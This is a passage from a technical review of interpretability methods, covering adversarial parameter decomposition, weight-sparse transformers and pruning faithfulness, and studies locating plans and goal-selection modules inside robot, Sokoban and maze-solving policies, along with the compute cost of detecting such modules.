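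Specialisation can be too narrow to be useful. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on every kind of command in SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into moves. They then trained masks on subsets that still illustrated all the rules. The weights that the masks kept often failed on combinations of commands that these subsets had left out. The networks had therefore learned weights for particular combinations, although the same rules covered all of them.

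Someone has to define the subtasks before training a mask for each. This is a limitation for an unfamiliar policy, because the search is supposed to produce the list of subtasks.

### When a weight serves two functions

Individual weights can also take part in several functions. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, which are (1, 1) when the goal is above the agent and (1, −1) when an obstacle is near. Its weights form a 2×2 matrix:

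$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{part 1}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{part 2}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs are (4, 2) for the goal and (2, −2) for the obstacle. Removing any of the three non-zero weights would change both outputs, so a mask for either function would keep all three and show no specialisation.

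The two parts on the right separate the functions. Each is a rank-one matrix, a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The row determines which inputs the part responds to, and the column determines what it adds to the outputs. Part 1 adds the two inputs, which gives 2 for the goal and 0 for the obstacle. Part 2 subtracts them, which gives 0 for the goal and 2 for the obstacle. Removing Part 2 therefore doesn't change the output for the goal, and removing Part 1 doesn't change the output for the obstacle.

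The weight of 0 is the sum of 1 from one function and −1 from the other. Methods that infer structure from the size of the weights, such as spectral clustering, would miss both connections.

A matrix has many such decompositions, and the right one depends on the inputs. The same matrix could be split into its two columns, but then each of the two inputs would need both parts. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns would be the better choice.

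### Four requirements for the parts

Parameter decomposition searches for such parts in every weight matrix and needs no list of subtasks. Its most recent version is adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l\approx\sum_c \vec U^l_c\,(\vec V^l_c)^\top$$

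where $\vec V^l_c$ holds the row of part $c$ and $\vec U^l_c$ holds its column. They call the parts subcomponents. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method separate functions in superposition.

The parts must first sum to the original weights. Training rarely achieves this exactly, so the method treats the remainder as an extra part. It keeps the remainder small and requires the network to work without it.

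A second neural network takes the activations of the first as input and gives each part a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means the method can remove the part and 1 means it must stay. Training penalises the total importance so that as few parts as possible are necessary on any one input.

The third requirement is that the network can lose the unimportant parts in any combination, and partly as well as fully, without a change in its output. The method multiplies each part by

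$$m=g+(1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength. Training penalises the KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the altered network.

Finally, each part should be simple. A rank-one matrix is already simple, but it can still combine two unrelated functions, for example if both write to the same outputs. Penalizing total importance does not favor separating them, because one part that matters on 1,000 tokens adds as much to the total as two parts that matter on 500 tokens each. Each part therefore gets an extra penalty of $s\log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of tokens on which it matters. This grows slightly faster than $s$, so the penalty is 9,967 for the combined part and 8,969 in total for the two separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues say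 they are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

### From attribution to an adversary

The method is the third in a series of methods that differ mainly in how they decide which parts an input needs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) summarises the first two. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used attribution to pick the parts that contributed most to each output, and kept only those. Each part was as large as the whole network, which made the method computationally demanding. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the rank-one parts and the learned importance values, and tested those values by choosing each $r$ at random.

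Removing parts at random is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant ones together. If the 2×2 example had two more parts, one equal to $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ and the other to its negative, they would cancel and leave the matrix unchanged. On the input (1, 1), removing both has no effect, so both look unimportant. But removing only the negative one raises the first output from 4 to 6.

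Random removal would detect this pair, but it can miss many small ones. Suppose a decomposition has 100 cancelling pairs, each able to shift an output by 0.02. With random values of $r$, the shifts mostly offset one another and typically total about 0.08. An adversary that keeps every positive part and removes every negative one would shift the output by 2.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of $r$ to make the predictions as bad as possible. When they trained a decomposition without one, an adversary applied afterwards could make the model's predictions worse than random guesses by removing only parts that were supposed to be unimportant.

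An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test, however, because even a correct decomposition could fail it. In a network with superposition, inactive functions add a little noise to every output. The noise is harmless because it mostly cancels, but an adversary could keep all the noise of one sign and remove the rest. For evaluation, the adversary must therefore use the same values for a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit the noise on a particular text. How robust a good decomposition should be is still an open question.

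### Toy models with known mechanisms

Researchers can check the method on a network whose mechanism they already know. Christensen and Smith used stochastic parameter decomposition on a small transformer with two attention layers. Its input was a sequence of tokens with a special marker at a random position and again at the end, and it had to output the token that followed the first marker. To do this, the first layer must record which token follows the first marker, and the second must find that token from the final marker's position and copy it.

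In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which tokens the layer draws on, and the value matrix determines what it copies from them. The decomposition found a single part in five of the six matrices, and each of these parts mattered mainly at the token where the two-step mechanism would use it. The remaining matrix, which copies the answer, had 11 parts. Christensen and Smith think it needs several because it must distinguish 128 possible tokens. One mechanism can therefore consist of many rank-one parts.

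The decomposed network gave almost the same answers as the original, but its first layer distributed attention differently, with a KL divergence of 0.385 (compared with 0.002 in the second layer). Similar outputs therefore do not guarantee that two networks compute them in the same way. Christensen and Smith also acknowledge that the true mechanism is difficult to establish even in toy transformers.

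Christensen and Smith then decomposed the language model GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and the other linking Tiger Woods to golf. Suppressing two parts that responded to Bryant's name made the model much less likely to predict "basketball", with little effect on other facts. But so few examples leave most of the weights unconstrained, so training can use them to build a new, smaller circuit instead of finding the existing one. They reduced this risk by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time. Decomposing a policy on a narrow set of situations would carry the same risk.

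### Decomposing a whole language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a large collection of texts. They gave the method 38,912 rank-one parts to represent the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and an average of 205 had some importance at each token.

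The table shows how well the decomposed model predicted new text. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

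Keeping only the parts labelled important raised the loss by 0.23, to a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The parts labelled unimportant therefore account for much of what the model learned after that point.

The adversary did far more damage. After 20 steps of optimisation, it produced a KL divergence of 0.83, which would reduce the probability of a prediction from 100% to 44%. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, a divergence of 0.7 was enough to call a group of neurons necessary. By that standard, some combinations of the supposedly unimportant parts are necessary. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness, but they think much more robustness than this is possible.

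The parts often spanned several of the model's built-in units. Each attention layer has six heads, which attend to earlier tokens separately, and researchers often treat each head as having its own function. In the second layer, one query part and one key part together directed attention to recent tokens, and both had substantial weights in several heads. Removing their combined contribution destroyed this attention in every head where it had been strong, so a search for a single responsible head would have found only part of the mechanism.

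The main alternative is the transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate a feedforward layer using many features, few of which are active at once. When each method replaced all four feedforward layers, parameter decomposition lost less accuracy for the same number of active elements, under three ways of counting them. However, the transcoders had been trained to imitate each layer, while the decomposition had been trained to preserve the final predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both for the final predictions, parameter decomposition no longer had a clear advantage, although the transcoders did well mainly under the conditions they had been trained for.

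Transcoders given more features used nearly all of them, often by splitting a broad feature into narrow ones. Parameter decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether it had half the usual capacity or four times as much, so the number of parts seems to depend more on the network than on the researchers' settings. Transcoders can also misrepresent the order of a computation. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gives the same answers.

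Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part by hand to see whether a person could use the parts to change the model. The part responded to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They left its row unchanged so that it would respond to the same inputs, and replaced its column with one that strongly promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

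The researchers compared the hand edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a weight matrix from examples. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the edit did. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because the researchers had used the part itself to find the examples. But they chose this task because the model seemed to have parts that dealt only with emoticons, so the result is weak evidence of how often such an edit would work.

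### Six parts or 150?

The adversary also changed the researchers' explanation of how the model makes a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her". They first tested each set by removing all the other parts completely, then also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial removal.

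| Treatment of the other parts | Probability of "her" with 6 parts kept | Probability of "her" with 150 parts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Kept at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Chosen by the adversary | Less than 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry to the next word the information that the princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. The six are sufficient in the usual sense, and they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does. But the model also contains parts that favour other words, which the six cannot suppress. The longer list includes many of the parts that suppress them.

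This matters for every test that keeps a group and disables the rest, including the one Shilov and colleagues used. They found their groups on other prompts, so those groups are less likely to pass by accident than the six parts Bushnaq and colleagues selected for this one sentence. But a group of neurons that passes may still be only a small part of the mechanism. Setting the remaining neurons to random or adversarial strengths, and not just to zero, would show how much of the mechanism the group leaves out.

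### Clustering the parts by description length

Each rank-one part belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism can run through several layers. In an appendix, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a way to group subcomponents into larger components. It follows the principle of minimum description length, according to which the best grouping is the one that allows the shortest description of what the network uses on each input. The cost of a grouping is

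$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\left(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ matters, and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one parts in it. A group matters whenever at least one of its parts has an importance above 0.01.

Each time a group matters, the description has to include its name, which takes $\log_2 k$ bits, and its contents, which add $\alpha$ to the length for each part. Merging two groups that usually matter together saves bits because they then share one name, but merging two that seldom matter together wastes bits because the description has to include the contents of both even when only one matters.

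Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits. Two of the groups have one part each, and each matters on 1,000 tokens. If both matter on 900 of the same tokens, the merged group matters on 1,100 tokens. With $\alpha=1$, merging reduces the description length from 2 × 1,000 × (10 + 1), or 22,000, to 1,100 × (10 + 2), or 13,200. The table ignores the tiny reduction from having one fewer group to name.

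| Tokens on which both matter | $\alpha=1$: separate / merged | $\alpha=10$: separate / merged |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 22,000 / **13,200** | 40,000 / **33,000** |
| 500 | 22,000 / **18,000** | **40,000** / 45,000 |
| 100 | **22,000** / 22,800 | **40,000** / 57,000 |

The value of $\alpha$ therefore determines how much overlap justifies a merge. For two parts that matter equally often, merging lowers the cost if

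$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $q$ is the share of one part's tokens on which the other also matters. In the example, $q$ must exceed 17% for $\alpha=1$ and 67% for $\alpha=10$.

The algorithm starts with every part in its own group and calculates how each possible merge would change the cost. It then picks a merge at random, weighted strongly toward the best ones, because always picking the best could lead to a poor final grouping. The five best merges together have about a 63% chance of being picked. The algorithm keeps merging until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing the cost. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of groups in advance, although $\alpha$ strongly influences that number.

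The printed formula for the change in cost seems to contain an error. It counts the tokens on which both groups matter, but it should count those on which at least one does. As written, it would make every merge look worthwhile and contradict the rule for $\alpha$ given in the same appendix.

Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the resulting groups, because most parts were already interpretable individually, and they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. In one group they did use, the parts came from two attention layers and all responded to opening angle brackets. Clustering would matter more for finding functional modules in a policy. In the grid policy, vertical movement involves all three weight matrices, so no single rank-one part could be the whole module.

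The algorithm again produces a partition, but of parts instead of neurons, so the same neuron can contribute to several groups. It compares parts only at the same token, so it misses mechanisms whose steps happen at different tokens. Like grouping by activity, it also merges two functions if the recorded situations always require both.

Clustering after training also makes the adversary stricter than necessary, because the adversary can remove two parts of the same mechanism separately even if they only need to be removable together. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could form the groups during training.

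### Training transformers with few weights

Another approach is to train the network so that its original weights are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this with language models by forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several hand-made tasks, they then pruned the model to isolate the circuit responsible. The circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, joined by a few easily understood connections. In a forum post with the same title, Leo Gao (2025) describes the circuits as global, meaning that they don't change between inputs. However, sparser models are less capable, according to the paper's conference version.

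As with the masks of Csordás and colleagues, someone has to choose the tasks first. Drori argues in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) that the pruning can also be misleading. Drori trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not reflect what the full models did.

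In one test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Pruning found a circuit of about ten nodes (neurons and similar units). Drori then changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, so the search had created this function by choosing which nodes to remove.

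Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One appeared to detect questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activity did not differ between questions and other sentences. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all words, whereas in the full model it focused on the name.

The circuits could also fail on new sentences. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the correct next word is a pronoun referring to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could do equally well by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 runs, 77 found a sufficiently accurate circuit, but many of these circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these same-gender prompts, so it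 could not have been relying on that shortcut.

Drori stresses that these results are evidence against the pruning method, not necessarily against sparse training. The results may also exaggerate the problem, because Drori set removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Setting them to zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori acknowledges that using averages might have produced more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task.

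One of the researchers behind parameter decomposition replied in the comments that they had seen the same problem in their own work. If a search can remove any nodes, it can choose ones whose effects cancel in exactly the way that produces the right answer. The commenter recommended removing random or adversarial subsets instead. They suspected that recent work on neurons might have the same problem, but had not checked. The six parts that predict "her" illustrate the point.

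In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) provide evidence that doesn't depend on this kind of pruning. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to specify where the weight matters. If a program is good, restoring the weight only in the places it specifies should repair most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should repair little.

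Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only on the tokens the program selects leaves an increase of 0.002, those tokens account for 80% of the original increase. If restoring it only on the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.009, the other tokens account for 10%. The program's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), which is 80%. A weight counted as interpretable if its best program scored at least 75% and selected no more than half of all tokens.

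The programs also had to work on ten new sets of text, so the test measures prediction as well as fit. In the sparse models of Gao and colleagues and of Drori, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed reliably, compared with only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to describe, although most remain unexplained. Removing weights one at a time also misses those that can replace one another, as the neurons that promote vowels after "an" can.

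## What is known about parts of larger policies, and what automation would cost

The MiniGrid policies had 64 hidden neurons each, whereas policies that control robots can have billions of weights. Researchers who study these larger policies usually start with a question about one behaviour and search for the part responsible. Their results suggest what an automatic method would have to find.

### Robots that follow written instructions

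A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most build on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. Many add a smaller network, called the action expert, to generate the movements.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers of the action expert where the instruction affects the movement. They took 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed the instructions, for example from "left" to "right". Then they restored the original activations in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the predicted movement closer to the original, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

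In tests, the models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, but much less to an instruction that named an object missing from the scene. In GR00T N1.7, the effect was mainly in early layers that draw on the vision-language model. In π0.5, it was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

Wulff and Cangelosi also estimated these effects from gradients, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many layers the policy has. The estimates closely matched the exact test for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. These were tests of whole layers, but the results suggest that a search based on attribution, like that of Shilov and colleagues, could work on one policy and fail on a similar one.

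In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five robot models with 450 million to 7 billion weights. They recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into the same model during another. When they overwrote two layers of π0.5's action expert at every step, the movement resembled the recorded task more than the requested one in 99.6% of cases, excluding cases where it was about equally similar to both. Success at the requested task fell to 2.6%. Random changes of the same size did not steer the robot towards the recorded task.

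Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, not to objects. They repeated the test on a real arm after moving the target object 10 to 15 cm. With the copied activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

However, the choice of layers may guarantee much of this result. The expert has 18 layers, and the researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17, which are the last two if the numbering starts at 0. Almost nothing follows them except the conversion into movements, so copying in their recorded activations is close to replaying the recorded movement, whatever the camera shows. Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so the intact policy did use the camera image.

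In SmolVLA, the smallest of the five models, copying activations recorded during one task into the action expert imposed that task in 78.6% of cases, and the arm reached for the wrong places. Copying them into the vision-language part did so in only 25.6%, and the arm mostly stalled. In four of the five models, editing the vision-language activations at the positions of the instruction restored the choice of goal when there was no instruction. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. These results are good evidence that one part selects the goal and another produces the movement, but the models' designers had built these parts in.

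Other studies look for smaller parts. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that activating feedforward neurons associated with words such as "up" and "slow" changed the height and speed of simulated and real robots, but someone had to choose the words first. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also starts from features that people specify, which lets researchers check the results against a known answer. It contrasts this with work that trains sparse autoencoders on π0.5. Autoencoders need no list of features, but researchers must then interpret each feature from the episodes that activate it most.

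### A plan inside a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) presents evidence that a network trained by reinforcement learning stores a plan. The evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that read information from activations. Changing the activations to alter a probe's prediction of where a box would go also altered where the box went.

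Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the network's channels represent its plan. The network has three recurrent convolutional layers, which run three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels with one activation per square of a 10×10 board, so the hidden state has 96 channels and 9,600 activations. The researchers inspected every channel and classified 59 as path channels. A path channel for "down", for example, is active on squares from which a box or the agent will later move down.

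To test this classification, they zeroed the stored values of selected channels and recomputed those channels from the previous observation alone. This removed long-term information but kept the results of short-term computation.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

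Since erasing 37 path channels did four times as much damage as erasing 37 others, the number of channels does not explain the difference.

In another test, the researchers edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. Over 10,000 steps, this worked 86.3% of the time with the box-movement channels and 53.2% of the time with the agent-movement channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The rates for the earlier probes were 82.5% and 20.7%.

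Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out from the weights how the plan develops. Some weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Others make the channels for different directions suppress each other, so that one path wins. This explanation led to a fix for a failure on boards larger than those used in training, where the path activations faded before the forward and backward paths met. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 before.

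The account is still incomplete. It leaves 21 channels without a label and doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another.

### A maze agent with more than one goal

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a convolutional policy with 3.5 million weights. During training, the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

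The researchers looked at the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network and picked out 11 that seemed to track the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with activations from other mazes and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

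Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers measured this as the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making each move along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this per-move probability averaged 0.647, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. Putting cheese on the square raised it further, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese, and the 11 channels are only part of the module.

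For chess, Taufeeque and colleagues cite evidence that strong networks represent positions a few moves ahead, but they note that this work covers particular mechanisms and not the whole algorithm. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a recurrent network whose neurons formed four populations with different roles, including one that encoded positive values of the main input signal and another that encoded negative values. The paper identified these populations by analyzing the network's dynamics, but they were also reflected in its connections, so clustering the weights might have found them.

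### Which parts could a grouping algorithm have found?

None of these parts came from community detection, but some would be good test cases for it.

| Part | What people had to do | How grouping might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and movement pathways in robot models | Build the pathways separately, then choose the layers and tasks to test | By weights, though this would only rediscover the design |
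| Neurons for "up" or "slow" in robot models | Choose the words and match neurons to them | By similar effects on the robot's movement |
| Path channels in Sokoban | Inspect and label 96 channels | By signed weights or by activity over several steps |
| Cheese channels in the maze | Move the cheese, pick out channels and tune the edits | By activity, if the cheese appears in many places |

The Sokoban network would be an easy first test, because its 96 channels form only 4,560 pairs and the results could be checked against the hand-made labels. The result would probably depend on how the method treats the signs of the weights. Channels for different directions suppress each other, so a method that preserves signs might return one group per direction, while one that uses absolute values might combine them into a single planning group. Either would be a reasonable description of the network,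 but 29 of the path channels combine several directions and don't fit correctly into any one group in a partition by direction.

Grouping channels by activity is also difficult here because their maps are shifted relative to the board, so two channels can represent the same square at different positions. An algorithm that compares channels square by square would miss some related pairs. Taufeeque and colleagues had to try 25 shifts for each channel to align it with the board.

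They also automated part of the labelling. Their method labels a channel if it is almost always more active when a particular move follows than when that move doesn't. The method identified the channels for box and agent movements with an F1 score of 73.7%, a measure that penalises both omissions and false matches. It also found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of four networks trained from different random weights, so these roles recur across training runs. But the labels came from the manual study, so the method would not have discovered planning channels by itself.

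In the maze agent, the activations of the cheese channels should correlate because they rise at the same squares. In recordings from training, they would also correlate with any channels that track the top-right corner, because the cheese was always near it. Separating the two groups requires recordings from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which a researcher would think to make only if they already suspected the problem.

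No one seems to have published a module-detection study on language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. The method of Shilov and colleagues could in principle be applied to these agents, with the agent's history as the prompt. But the method examines only one predicted token at a time, and an agent may write many tokens to issue a single command. Describing one action would then require combining the results for all the tokens in the command.

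### Memory and computing time

For a large policy such as Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 feedforward neurons, a full correlation table would have about 2.1 × 10¹¹ entries and take up roughly 840 GB at four bytes per entry. The table is symmetric, so storing half of it would be enough, and that half would fit across the eight 80 GB graphics cards that Grant and colleagues had for their experiments. The 24 GB card that Soligo and colleagues used could hold a full table for about 77,000 neurons.

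For the small MiniGrid policies, computing the correlations took most of the detection time, mainly because it required running 10,000 episodes to collect activations. The episodes ran in parallel, so running 10,000 took hardly longer than running fewer, but they used all of the graphics card's memory. Louvain's running time seemed to grow in proportion to the number of links, although Soligo and colleagues caution that they tested only small networks.

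The table gives rough estimates for an agent the size of Llama, assuming 10,000 episodes of 1,000 tokens each and hardware that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token.

| Step | Operations | Time | If the number of neurons grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on ten million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 27 minutes | At least 10 times as many |
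| Fill the full correlation table | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 12 hours | 100 times as many |
| Compute all eigenvectors of the table | About 10¹⁷ or more | 16 minutes or more | 1,000 times as many |
| Visit every link once in Louvain | About 10¹¹ | Depends on memory speed | 100 times as many |
| Count pairs among the top five neurons per layer | About 10¹¹ | Depends on memory speed | No change with the same number of layers |

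These times are optimistic because an agent must finish one action before it receives the next observation, and programs that compute eigenvectors usually run well below the hardware's full speed. A well-equipped laboratory could still run every step.

Computing eigenvectors scales worst because the work grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Spectral clustering needs only one eigenvector per group, and faster methods can compute a few eigenvectors without computing the rest. These methods help less if the network has thousands of groups, as Llama seems to.

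The Louvain method doesn't compute eigenvectors, but a full correlation graph still has 10¹¹ links. Building the graph from weights instead of correlations wouldn't necessarily reduce that number. In a transformer, feedforward neurons add their outputs to signals that all later layers receive, so almost any neuron can influence almost any neuron in a later layer.

Shilov and colleagues avoid building the full graph by keeping only 150 neurons per prompt. These form 11,175 pairs, about nine million times fewer than in the full network, or about 1.1 × 10¹¹ pair counts over ten million prompts. Since a link requires at least five shared prompts, the graph can have at most about 22 billion links, and probably has far fewer. Selecting the neurons requires a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass but still far less than filling the full table. The saving is worthwhile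 only if attribution selects the right neurons, and the results for π0.5 suggest it may not.

Storage is an easier problem. The feedforward activations for one token take up 1.8 MB, so ten million tokens would need about 18 TB. A program can avoid storing the activations by updating running totals for the correlations after each token.

Real robots have a different bottleneck, the time each episode takes to run, which faster processors do not shorten. If an episode takes a minute, one robot needs almost seven days of continuous running to complete 10,000 episodes.

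### Images without ready-made labels

More computing power doesn't help identify what information a module uses. The grid policy received eight numbers with known meanings, so a person could tell from its connections which obstacle or coordinate reached each module. In an image, the same pixel can show a wall, a box or the goal, so a person can learn little about what a module detects from its connection to that pixel.

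For Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues could compare channels with the exact positions of boxes and targets. Camera images don't come with a list of objects and their positions, so someone has to decide which objects and properties to label.

Even accurate labels can be ambiguous. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual position vary together in the training data, so a feature that seems to represent the object may represent the position. Moving the object would distinguish the two, which more detailed images would not do.

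### Modules spread over time

Members of a module don't have to be active at the same time. In some Sokoban levels, two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later move while a short-term channel handles the earlier one. Once the earlier move is over, the stored move passes to its own short-term channel. Correlating activations at the same step could miss the link between the long-term channel and the short-term channel that takes over from it.

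One solution is to also correlate each neuron with the others at earlier steps, using a separate table for each delay. The long-term channels predict moves up to about 50 steps ahead, so this would take 50 tables, or about 42 TB for a network the size of Llama. A fixed delay may still miss the connection between storing a move and making it, because the time between the two varies from level to level.

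Models with attention have a similar problem within a single decision. π0.5 plans 50 movements at once and has a separate token for each. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the action activations and put the reconstructions back into the model. The robot succeeded in 81% of episodes when they reconstructed each token separately, but in only 3% when they averaged the activations over all 50 tokens. Although the autoencoders reproduced more than 95% of the variance in the averaged activations, the average itself no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it.

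Averaging reduced the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, the largest of the five models, from 80% to 7%, but hardly affected SmolVLA. Adding the reconstruction as a correction, instead of replacing the original activations with it, eliminated the drop for OpenVLA-OFT. Yu and colleagues average over tokens when they group the neurons of language models, so anyone applying their method to a robot policy would first need to check what the average leaves out.

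### Rare situations

A module that prevents accidents may be active only in rare situations. If a situation arises in one episode out of 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 recorded episodes contain no example of it. Recording about 30,000 episodes gives a 95% chance of capturing it at least once. The method of Shilov and colleagues requires at least five prompts for a link, and a 95% chance of capturing the situation at least five times requires about 92,000 episodes.

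Even when a recording includes a rare situation, correlations may not reveal which neurons are linked in it. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time, independently of each other, except that both are always active when a person steps in front of the robot. If this happens in one step out of 1,000, the correlation between the neurons is only 0.001. In 30,000 independent steps, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.006, so the link would be too weak to detect this way, even though the recording contains about 30 examples.

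Creating such situations deliberately is more efficient than recording more ordinary episodes. One way is to alter the game, as Blüml and colleagues did. Altered games can also reveal situations that the designers did not consider important, but someone still has to choose the alterations.

### Modules that change with further training

Developers often continue to train a policy after someone has studied it. Evidence from language models suggests that reinforcement learning changes only part of the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it updates a small subnetwork even when every weight can change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 5 to 30% of the weights change, and that these are largely the same weights in independent runs.

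This doesn't mean that 70 to 95% of the modules stay the same. If training changed 5% of the weights at random, a group with 100 connections would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one changed weight. Real changes are probably more concentrated, and a changed weight doesn't necessarily alter what a group does. But a group whose weights stay the same can behave differently if its inputs change. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger and more varied activity in the internal connections of language models trained this way to solve mathematical problems.

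Results from the Sokoban network are more encouraging. The mutual suppression between directions appeared after 19 million of the two billion training steps, and the pattern stayed the same as the weights involved continued to grow. For a structure this stable, repeating the intervention tests after each round of training might be enough. If a group fails a test, the search has to start again. The tests could also miss new modules because they cover only the old ones.

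### Too many combinations to test

In the robot models that Grant and colleagues examined, removing a single autoencoder feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of concept-task pairs, which suggests that many features have substitutes. Finding these substitutes requires disabling several parts together.

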